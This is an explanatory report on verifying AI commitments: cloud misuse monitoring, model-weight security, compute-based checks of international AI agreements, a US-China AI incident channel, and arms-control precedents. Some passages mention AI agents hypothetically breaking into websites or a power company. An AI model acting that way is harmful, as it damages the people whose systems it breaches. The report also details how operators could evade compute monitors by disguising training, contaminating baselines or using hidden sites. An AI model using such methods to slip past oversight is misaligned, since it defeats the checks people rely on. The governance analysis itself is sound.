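When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, each company has part of what is needed to detect misuse. The developer knows the most about what its model can do, while the cloud company handles the traffic and usually knows who the customer is.

In 2025 Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting out AI models, stated that the models' developers had no access to customers' prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft made a similar promise to customers who used OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Businesses want this privacy because their prompts contain confidential material, but it prevents developers from searching for misuse themselves. Amazon checked for abuse on Bedrock automatically, without people reading the prompts.

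A developer's own monitoring can catch much less misuse when some customers use its models through clouds whose alerts it never sees. Suppose a developer detects half of the misuse on its own service, but 40% of all use goes through such clouds. If misuse is spread evenly, the developer will detect only 30% of the total. The cloud companies may detect some of the rest, but the developer cannot count on this unless they report it.

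When a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, their contract should specify who runs the filters, who reviews the alerts, who can cut off a customer and how soon the cloud company must inform the developer of problems. The cloud company could send the developer counts of alerts and descriptions of serious cases without revealing ordinary customers' prompts. The developer would also need to share what it learns about new kinds of misuse with the cloud company.

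Customers with special access raise a similar problem, since they may get a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave some partners access to Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards, and on 31 August 2026 it was still developing practices for them. Anthropic may already have had private terms with these partners, but outsiders could not judge what the partners had promised.

### Which levels of security need outside help?

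A developer's promise to protect its model weights depends on suppliers even if the developer never sells the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security according to the attackers that each should stop. (Lahav, who runs Irregular, is one of its authors.)

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers working alone or in small groups |
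| 3 | Criminal organisations and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

A developer can do much of the work for the lower levels itself. Anthropic, for example, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to its weights, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These steps make theft harder, but they do not by themselves show which level the company has reached.

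The higher levels depend increasingly on hardware. A computer can store encrypted weights, but ordinary chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and an attacker who controls the machine could copy them then. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data protected while working on it. Only a chipmaker can build in this protection, and a developer has limited means of checking for design flaws or tampering during manufacture. A developer that rents its chips also depends on the cloud company to configure them properly and guard the building.

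Karnofsky says that no developer can currently reach Level 5, the top of the scale. RAND concluded that some of the necessary protections were not yet available to buy, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies. These agencies know more about how foreign states attack and have access to intelligence that a company cannot collect when it vets its staff.

A developer that promises level 5 by a certain date is also promising work by chipmakers and a government, which may not have agreed to do it. The developer could make a more credible promise by committing to finish its own measures by that date, publishing what it still needs from each supplier, and holding back any model that requires level 5 until an outside team has tested the complete system.

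## How can rival developers and states check each other without giving away secrets?

A developer can inspect its suppliers because it pays them, but it has no such leverage over a rival. The rival's training code, data and unreleased models would show whether it is keeping a promise, but they are also what it most wants to keep secret. Governments have the same problem, and they also worry that an inspector may be a spy. Researchers have therefore looked for things that one side can measure without learning much else, usually starting with computing power.

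### Why start with computing power?

AI chips are easier to track than software, data or ideas for training methods, which people can copy or email in seconds. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tracking chips rather than electricity or algorithms because those have broader uses. It covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. This exempts university laboratories and personal computers, but it would also miss someone running a dangerous model on a few chips.

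Take a developer with 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it can carry out

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Whether this is too much depends on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit the compute used in a training run. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the two loosest are 10²⁷. Our developer's run would exceed two of the four limits.

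The strictest limit comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would also require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.

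At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in 29 days. An inspector might therefore have to find misuse in just 1% of the developer's machines.

### What would a random inspection find?

If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are training a banned model, an inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The number of chips the inspector needs to examine depends on the share being misused, so 300 would also be enough for a million chips if 10,000 of them were misused.

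This calculation assumes the inspector has a complete list of chips. If the 1,000 chips are in a building that the developer never declared, the inspector could examine all 100,000 declared chips without finding them.

It also assumes that the inspector recognises misuse. If the developer labels the banned training as ordinary customer service, and the inspector notices only one time in five, the chance of detection falls to 45%. If the chips do banned work only a tenth of the time and the inspector can see only what they are doing during the inspection, the chance falls to 26%. Inspectors therefore need reliable records of past use.

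A developer might also do without a large site. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that training spread over many small, unregistered sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. Rahman recommends combining chip registries with whistleblowing, inspections and intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks that cover these problems:

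1. Check that the developer produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
2. Check that those models, data and code have the required properties, such as passing a safety test.
3. Check that the developer has accounted for all use of its known data centres.
4. Check that it has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips.

A developer that wants to cheat will do so where verifiers are least likely to catch it. If verifiers would catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 20% at hidden ones, the developer will use a hidden site and face a 20% chance of being caught.

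Verifiers can use compute accounting at known sites. The data centre records what every chip did, and the verifiers check the records and work out whether the chip-hours not accounted for would be enough for a violation. Our developer's 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the verifiers would have to account for about 99.7% of them to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If they checked about 1,000 randomly chosen chip-hours and found no false entries, they could be 95% confident that the records met this threshold (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), provided they could recognise a false entry.

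### The methods compared

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and site inspections | How many declared chips there are, and where | Size and layout of data centres | Usable now if inspectors get access | Smuggled or unregistered chips |
| Workload classification | Whether a chip is training a model or doing undeclared work | Patterns of power use | Tested on single chips | New disguises and false alarms |
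| Replaying sampled training steps | That declared training happened as claimed | Very little if both sides trust the computers that do the replay | Still in research | No evidence about additional, undeclared work |
| Security features in chips | Which programs a chip ran | Signed records of activity | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough for a treaty | Tampering by a chipmaker or a state |
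| Network taps | That declared work matches the data entering and leaving | Fingerprints of the data | Designed but not built | Other ways of getting data out |
| Secure enclaves | How a particular model did on an agreed test | The agreed result | Early versions exist | Attacks on the hardware by a state |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a stated calculation is correct | Almost nothing else | Not ready for frontier training | No evidence about undeclared calculations |
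| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites, purchases or plans | Whatever an agency can discover | Usable now | Uncertain results that are hard to share |
| Protected whistleblowing | Violations that employees know about | What an employee reports | Usable now | A small and loyal group of violators |

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors would also need to track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few factories make them.

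Chips could eventually confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location without revealing the exact building. But anyone who extracts the key could put it in a different machine and send replies from there.

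Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because developers can link small sites together and hidden buildings may be hard to detect. The MIRI draft does both, combining supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with power monitoring, intelligence work and inspections of suspicious sites. Using both makes sense because a chip registry is weakest for chips bought before it existed.

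### Telling what a chip is doing

Once inspectors have found a chip, they still need to know what it is doing. Chips already report their power use and temperature, but the owner's software reads those reports and could replay old ones from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip.

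Software that analysed a chip's electrical current distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip's power use dips when it periodically updates the model's weights, a step it spends mostly moving data.

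Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested their software on each disguise after showing it the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the hardest, which mixes small updates into ordinary inference, it caught between 48% and 88%. A rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%, but the researchers added it to deal with this disguise, so it might not work as well against a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would make cheating more expensive even when it went undetected.

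Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to avoid predicting how hidden training might be disguised by training software only on permitted work and having it flag anything different. On the test day, the software caught all 188 periods of hidden training that the recordings captured in full, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

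These are impressive results for one chip running a small model. At the same rate of false alarms, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, but even if it were a thousand times lower, inspectors would face about 270 a day. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake.

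Kimpson's method also depends on clean recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can end up classifying training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. In one test, contaminating about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of training. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly run some disguised training themselves to check that the alarm still works.

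Estimating how much computing a chip has done is harder than recognising the type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the fact that every operation uses energy, but not always the same amount. An operator can do the declared work more cheaply than the verifier expects and spend the difference on hidden work. The most it can hide within the energy budget is

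(declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

For example, suppose a declared operation could use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy and a hidden one could use as little as 0.5. Even if the overhead were known exactly, the operator could hide 40% as much work as it declares, as long as the chip had enough time left to run it.

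Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers found that power readings alone could miss hidden work equal to as much as 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster.) This is an upper bound, but they also found a schedule that actually hid 41%. Power meters alone are therefore not much use for enforcing a compute limit.

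### Replaying part of the training

To check that declared training really happened, verifiers can repeat randomly chosen parts of it:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model, along with the code and data it used since the previous save.
2. It gives the verifiers a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes but does not reveal what is in it.
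3. After training, the verifiers choose some of the intervals between saves at random.
4. Computers that both sides trust repeat those intervals and compare the results with the developer's saved versions.

The developer cannot rewrite its records once it has handed over the hashes, and it does not know in advance which intervals the verifiers will choose. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so verifiers have to tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could design code or data so that a false record replays correctly.

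The shared computers are probably a bigger obstacle. Whoever controls them could steal the model, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

### Checking what goes in and out

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator could confirm that no secrets were leaking. The device would also change the traffic's timing and technical labels, because an operator might otherwise hide messages in them.

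Later, the verifier would pick hashes at random and have the operator send the original data to a secure facility, which would check that the data match the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, regardless of the amount of traffic. That chance would drop to about 0.3% if only one record in a million were false.

Nobody had built the device when the researchers published the design, but they expected a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version. The device is meant to stop a developer who secretly trains a model inside the building from sending the results out through the cables. It would not prevent the training itself, and guards would still have to look for hidden transmitters or people carrying out storage drives.

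Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler version that limits how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. The limit would allow text answers but not the constant exchange of updates that large-scale training needs. In their example, each group has 128 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a group working alone for 90 days could do only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

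### Trusting the chips themselves

Security features in chips could give verifiers the most detailed view of what the chips are running. One such feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed log of every program the chip runs. But verifiers would have to trust everyone who designed and made the chip, and China and the United States might each suspect the other's chipmakers of building in a back door. Older chips without good enough security might need replacing.

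A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. A developer could load its model and a rival could load a safety test, and both would learn the result without seeing each other's material. This could supply some of the evidence about rivals that Anthropic's conditional promises require. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. They also note that the science of testing AI is immature, so an enclave might reliably report the result of a poor test.

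A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data involved. In principle, this could avoid the need to trust hardware. But Kimpson and colleagues note that existing proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and that an operator can easily satisfy some proofs of inference with a "hollow" model. A proof about one training run also doesn't show that the developer did not carry out another.

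According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals rely on on-chip measurement of compute, cryptographic proofs that training followed the rules, and privacy-preserving checks, but none of these yet meets the standard governments would need.

### Asking the people involved

Large AI projects need many people, any of whom might report a violation. If 500 employees know about one and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is over 99%. If only 50 know, the chance falls to about 40%. A government running a secret project would try to keep the group small and choose people it trusted, so the real chance could be much lower.

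Employees also need a safe way to report violations and protection from retaliation. An international agreement would have to protect them from their own governments as well as their employers, which is much harder. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what whistleblowers report and keeping their reports confidential, so that an employee can reveal a violation without publishing trade secrets.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other side's permission, using informants, intercepted communications, hacking or satellite images. But an agency that finds something may not be able to show its evidence without exposing how it was collected, in which case other countries would have to take its word.

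### How the layers cover each other's gaps

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that using several would provide backups.

Imagine a developer that secretly trains a model on chips it has declared are for serving customers. Power sensors show the chips using a lot of energy, so the developer claims that the customer workload is unusually demanding. The verifiers rerun part of the declared work and find that it should have used less energy. The developer then moves the training to a secret building with no sensors or taps. It still has to get chips, electricity and engineers there without a supplier, spy or employee revealing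 the site.

Kimpson and colleagues measured part of this effect. The upper bound on hidden work fell from 116% of capacity to 5.9% when verifiers could replay the declared work under known conditions and the operator also had to accept other restrictions on how it ran the chips.

Even that may be too much for a strict agreement. If the same percentage applied to our developer's 100,000 chips over 90 days, it would leave room for about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work. MIRI's researchers estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so the developer could hide more than ten training runs of that size.

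Layers of verification also help less if they can fail together. A corrupt inspector could put a power sensor in the wrong place and ignore a cable that should have a tap. Adding layers at known sites doesn't reduce the risk from hidden sites, for which verifiers depend mostly on chip records and people.

### Physical access as a substitute for technology

States may not have to wait for all this technology. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods needed years of research, but verification was probably feasible even at short notice if governments allowed enough physical access. If chips cannot report their location securely, inspectors can count them by hand. Temporary access to a developer's code can help inspectors learn what power readings to expect from its permitted work.

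The MIRI draft follows this approach. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips while the participating countries developed tamper-resistant controls. Better controls would then allow fewer inspections and more uses of the chips.

The drawback is that inspectors learn more. Someone who spends months in a data centre will see how the operator arranges and cools its machines, and could plant a listening device. MIRI's researchers acknowledge the risk of leaks and accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. States can still verify an agreement while the technology is immature, but they have to give up more secrecy, and those that distrust each other most will be the least willing to do that.

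### Will better methods make compute limits useless?

As training methods improve, a fixed compute limit permits more powerful training runs, so the parties would have to keep lowering it. The MIRI draft allows for changes, but violations of a lower limit would be harder to find because they would need fewer chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, which 111 chips could reach in 29 days. To have a 95% chance of finding one of those chips among 100,000, an inspector would have to examine about 2,700, compared with 300 under the original limit.

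MIRI's main answer is to restrict research too. Its draft would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification, while trying to keep the ban as narrow as possible. It cites existing government restrictions on some nuclear and chemical weapons research.

This answers the objection in principle, but a ban on research would be harder to verify than a limit on chips. A researcher can develop an idea with a whiteboard, and inspectors may not be able to easily tell whether a paper about making AI cheaper is also a step towards superintelligence. They would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers. Limits on chips would still help, since researchers usually need computing power to test whether an idea works at scale.

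Baker and colleagues also point out that frontier development still needs thousands of chips, even though methods have become more efficient. This supports using compute limits for now, but it does not show that a fixed limit would keep dangerous models out of reach for the decades that MIRI thinks a halt might need to last.

### What can rival companies exchange now?

While these methods develop, companies can at least warn each other about dangers, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do. For example, if one company finds a way past its model's safeguards, it can tell the others before criminals try it on their models.

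But these warnings are not enough to verify a promise to slow down, because the Forum's agreement does not cover two things rivals would need to know: how much compute a member is using and how quickly its unreleased models are improving.

Antitrust law is one reason companies may be reluctant to go further. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing plans for future training runs would be much riskier, because it could help companies coordinate when they release products and how much they invest. Even companies that use the information only for safety may have to persuade a court of that.

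The law treats separate decisions differently from agreements. A company can decide to pause and announce it, and a rival that reads the announcement can independently decide to pause too. The legal risk that Holland & Knight describes arises when the companies promise each other to pause. Unfortunately, that promise is also what would reassure each company that the other will not race ahead.

A shared auditor could collect confidential data from each company and tell the others only whether that company had complied, but this would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. A statement from the Justice Department that it does not intend to sue would not make the agreement lawful either, and customers or competitors could still bring their own cases. Developers would be much safer under a law that required them to slow down or that exempted a specific agreement.

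### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China took a first step towards exchanging warnings by agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one refers to AI.

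The announcement left out most of the details that would make the channel a checkable commitment. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

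Triolo also points out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on a warning it never receives. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it.

The US-China alert channel was still under development in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

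A working channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company during a test. A quick warning about what happened and how to block the agents could prevent retaliation without revealing anything about their training.

The channel would be much less useful for checking whether the other side is keeping a promise. If China reported nothing for a year, American officials could not tell whether no incidents had happened, nobody had detected them, or the government had decided not to mention them. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. But the channel could become more useful if the countries ever agree to limit AI development, because verifiers would get false alarms and need somebody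 on the other side to ask about them.

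## What does arms control show about promises that others must carry out?

If the United States and China ever agree to limit AI development, companies, chipmakers and other governments will have to carry out much of the agreement. States have made promises that depend on others before. In October 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors that South Korea and Japan would mostly pay for, although neither signed the deal.

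### The Agreed Framework

The deal, known as the Agreed Framework, ended an 18-month crisis, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. Plutonium can fuel a bomb, so the United States offered North Korea light-water reactors, which are less useful for making weapons, in exchange for giving up its plutonium-producing reactors.

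| Promise | Who made it | Who had to do the work | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reactors, about 2,000 megawatts in total | United States | A consortium, mostly with South Korean and Japanese money | 2003 | Workers poured the first concrete in 2002; the consortium gave up in 2006 |
| A contract to supply the reactors | United States | The consortium and North Korea | April 1995 | Signed in December 1995 |
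| 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year | United States | The consortium, with money that Congress had to approve | First deliveries by January 1995 | Arrived, sometimes late, until December 2002 |
| A freeze on existing reactors | North Korea | North Korea, with inspectors watching | November 1994 | Lasted until December 2002 |
| A full account of past plutonium | North Korea | North Korea and the inspectors | Before key reactor parts arrived | Never fell due |
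| Dismantling the old reactors | North Korea | North Korea | When the new reactors were finished | Never fell due |

The two sides could read the promise of reactors differently. The *Agreed Framework* (1994), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, commits the United States only to "make arrangements" for the reactors and to organise a consortium to finance and supply them. KEDO, the consortium the United States set up with South Korea and Japan, describes the same promise as an American commitment to "finance and construct" the reactors.

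South Korea later agreed to pay about 70% of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost, and Japan about $1 billion. The United States could therefore keep its promise only if the governments and parliaments of both countries kept providing the money. It also needed the support of Congress. Less than three weeks after the deal was signed, Republicans, many of whom disliked it, won control of both houses. Congress refused to fund the reactors and was often slow to approve money for the oil.

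North Korea could cause delays too, because the supply contract required it to agree on 14 detailed protocols with KEDO. At one point the two sides had negotiated only five of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. Each delay to the reactors also postponed the inspections that would have shown how much plutonium North Korea already had.

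The IAEA's inspectors could see that the named reactors and the plant for separating plutonium stayed shut. But the deal gave them no general right to search for uranium enrichment, another way to make bomb fuel. North Korea had promised to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment, but no one was assigned to check. When American officials suspected an underground site in the late 1990s, they had to negotiate for months to visit it, and found empty tunnels.

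In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. KEDO stopped its oil shipments that December. North Korea expelled the inspectors within weeks, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and restarted its reactor. KEDO ended the reactor project in May 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

### Who broke the deal?

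KEDO blames North Korea for failing to take the steps that the supply contract required. KEDO was not a neutral judge, but Joel Wit, who coordinated the State Department's work on the deal from 1995 to 2000, said that Washington had known since 1998 about North Korea's cheating on enrichment.

Others put more of the blame on the United States. The reactors were years behind schedule, the oil sometimes arrived late, and the two countries made little progress towards the normal relations they had promised each other. North Korea may have started enriching uranium as insurance against an American failure to deliver, but the timing doesn't settle whether that was the motive. American officials believed the programme had begun in the mid or late 1990s, when the reactor project was already slipping but nobody could yet be sure it would finish years late.

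American officials knew of the cheating for four years before the oil stopped. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to avoid acting on violations to protect the negotiations. But officials may have sensibly decided that a verified freeze on plutonium was worth keeping even if North Korea was cheating elsewhere. By 2002 there was a new administration, and some of its members wanted to end the deal. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence on enrichment gave him the means to destroy the deal.

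These explanations are compatible, and the design of the deal made each problem worse. The deal set no smaller penalty for a partial breach, so KEDO stopped the oil deliveries in response to cheating at unmonitored sites, and the freeze at the monitored sites collapsed. North Korea had also kept its spent fuel, from which it could still extract plutonium. A joint commitment on AI would be less fragile if those paying for it also signed it, and if the parties agreed in advance how to respond to a partial breach.

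### Syria's chemical weapons

In Syria, by contrast, the countries that shared the work did most of what they had promised. After a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Pressed by the United States and Russia, President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed to give up its chemical weapons under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

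Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and destroyed about a tenth of them at home. Its forces took the rest to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian ships carried them away. The United States neutralised the most dangerous chemicals on board a ship, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed the others. The last shipment left Syria on 23 June 2014, more than four months late.

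The helpers had easier jobs than KEDO. Each job was short and had a clear end, and inspectors could count containers at the dock. No helper had to persuade its parliament to fund a decade of construction in a hostile country. The weak point was the list of what Syria owned, which only Syria could supply.

Syria declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, and Al-Bab (2025) notes that the OPCW certified only that what Syria had declared was removed and dismantled. Inspectors would have reported that 100% of the declared stock was gone whether Syria had hidden nothing or a fifth of its weapons, so that figure was no evidence about what remained.

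The OPCW found gaps in Syria's account of its chemical weapons from 2014 onwards, and in 2017 international investigators blamed Assad's forces for another sarin attack. But inspectors could not enter many suspected sites until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. AP (2026) reports that Syria had by then declared 26 sites and that the OPCW suspected about 100 more. If all of those were chemical weapons sites, Syria had declared only about a fifth of the total.

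In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared weapons in Syria with the new government's help. Arab48 (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, of types Assad's forces had used in 2017 and 2013. In Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the OPCW's head at the time said the find confirmed that the old government had withheld information.

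Syria has since destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The search continues. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that in November inspectors identified more equipment probably connected with chemical weapons, and a Syrian minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

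The removal was still worthwhile, because it kept about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of a civil war. But inspectors could not finish checking Syria's declaration until a government with no wish to protect the programme took power.

### Treaties with and without inspectors

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors went to count and measure them. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

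The treaty provided for inspections only until 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) tentatively concludes that American monitoring, which by then relied mainly on intelligence, was good enough. But five years of accusations did not bring Russia back into compliance.

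The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention but expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a network of apparently civilian institutes called Biopreparat.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the plant. They learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

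Before 1991, Iraq had to declare its nuclear material, like other NPT members without nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked that none had gone missing. Iraq still ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones it had declared. Other countries discovered how far the programme had got only after defeating Iraq in the Gulf War.

Baker finds that Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities that these safeguards missed, but finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded site. Checks at declared sites probably deterred diversion there, but governments that wanted a bomb could build facilities elsewhere.

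According to experts Baker cites, the designers of the safeguards assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites, and that most countries lacked the skill to build a complete fuel supply alone. They also doubted that governments would accept inspectors with wide access.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA began using powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that requires countries to report more of their nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice.

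Each country decides separately whether to ratify the protocol, so a country with something to hide can decline. Even with the protocol, the IAEA depends on others to tell it where to look. In three of the four countries where it investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities, tips from intelligence agencies were its main or only lead. In the fourth, Iraq, it had exceptional powers because Iraq had lost a war.

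### When inspection reveals too much

More inspection may not fix all these failures. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it often makes agreement impossible, because an inspector who can see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to attack the country being inspected.

Their model has a condition for each side. Leaving out their allowance for delay, a state will keep its promise not to arm if

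[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state, which the state would lose if caught. G is what the state would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to make them.

With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 20 for S and 1 for k, and weapons that would be worth 60, the state keeps its promise as long as the chance of detection is at least 17%. If the weapons would be worth 110, the chance has to be at least 44%.

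The other condition sets an upper limit on inspection. At some level of openness, the inspecting state would learn enough to gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. If that level allows 40% detection, the two sides can agree on inspections in the case that needs 17% but not in the one that needs 44%. Inspection therefore depends on the inspecting state's promise not to exploit what it learns, which is itself very hard to verify.

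The table applies the argument to six cases that Coe and Vaynman studied and three that they did not test.

| Case | Could outsiders check without inspectors? | What else might inspectors have revealed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, because shipyards are hard to hide | Little, since nobody needed inspectors | Treaties |
| Armies and air forces, same period | No | Britain's shortage of military supplies | No treaty |
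| US and Soviet long-range missiles, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Little, since nobody needed inspectors | Treaty |
| INF talks, 1980–83 | No, because the missiles were mobile | Details of permitted weapons | No treaty |
| INF talks, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under new procedures | Treaty |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | No | How to reach Saddam Hussein | War |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | No | Defence research and trade secrets | Treaty without inspections; Soviet cheating |
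| North Korea, 1994–2002 | At known reactors, partly | Little at those reactors, more at military sites | Freeze at the known sites only |
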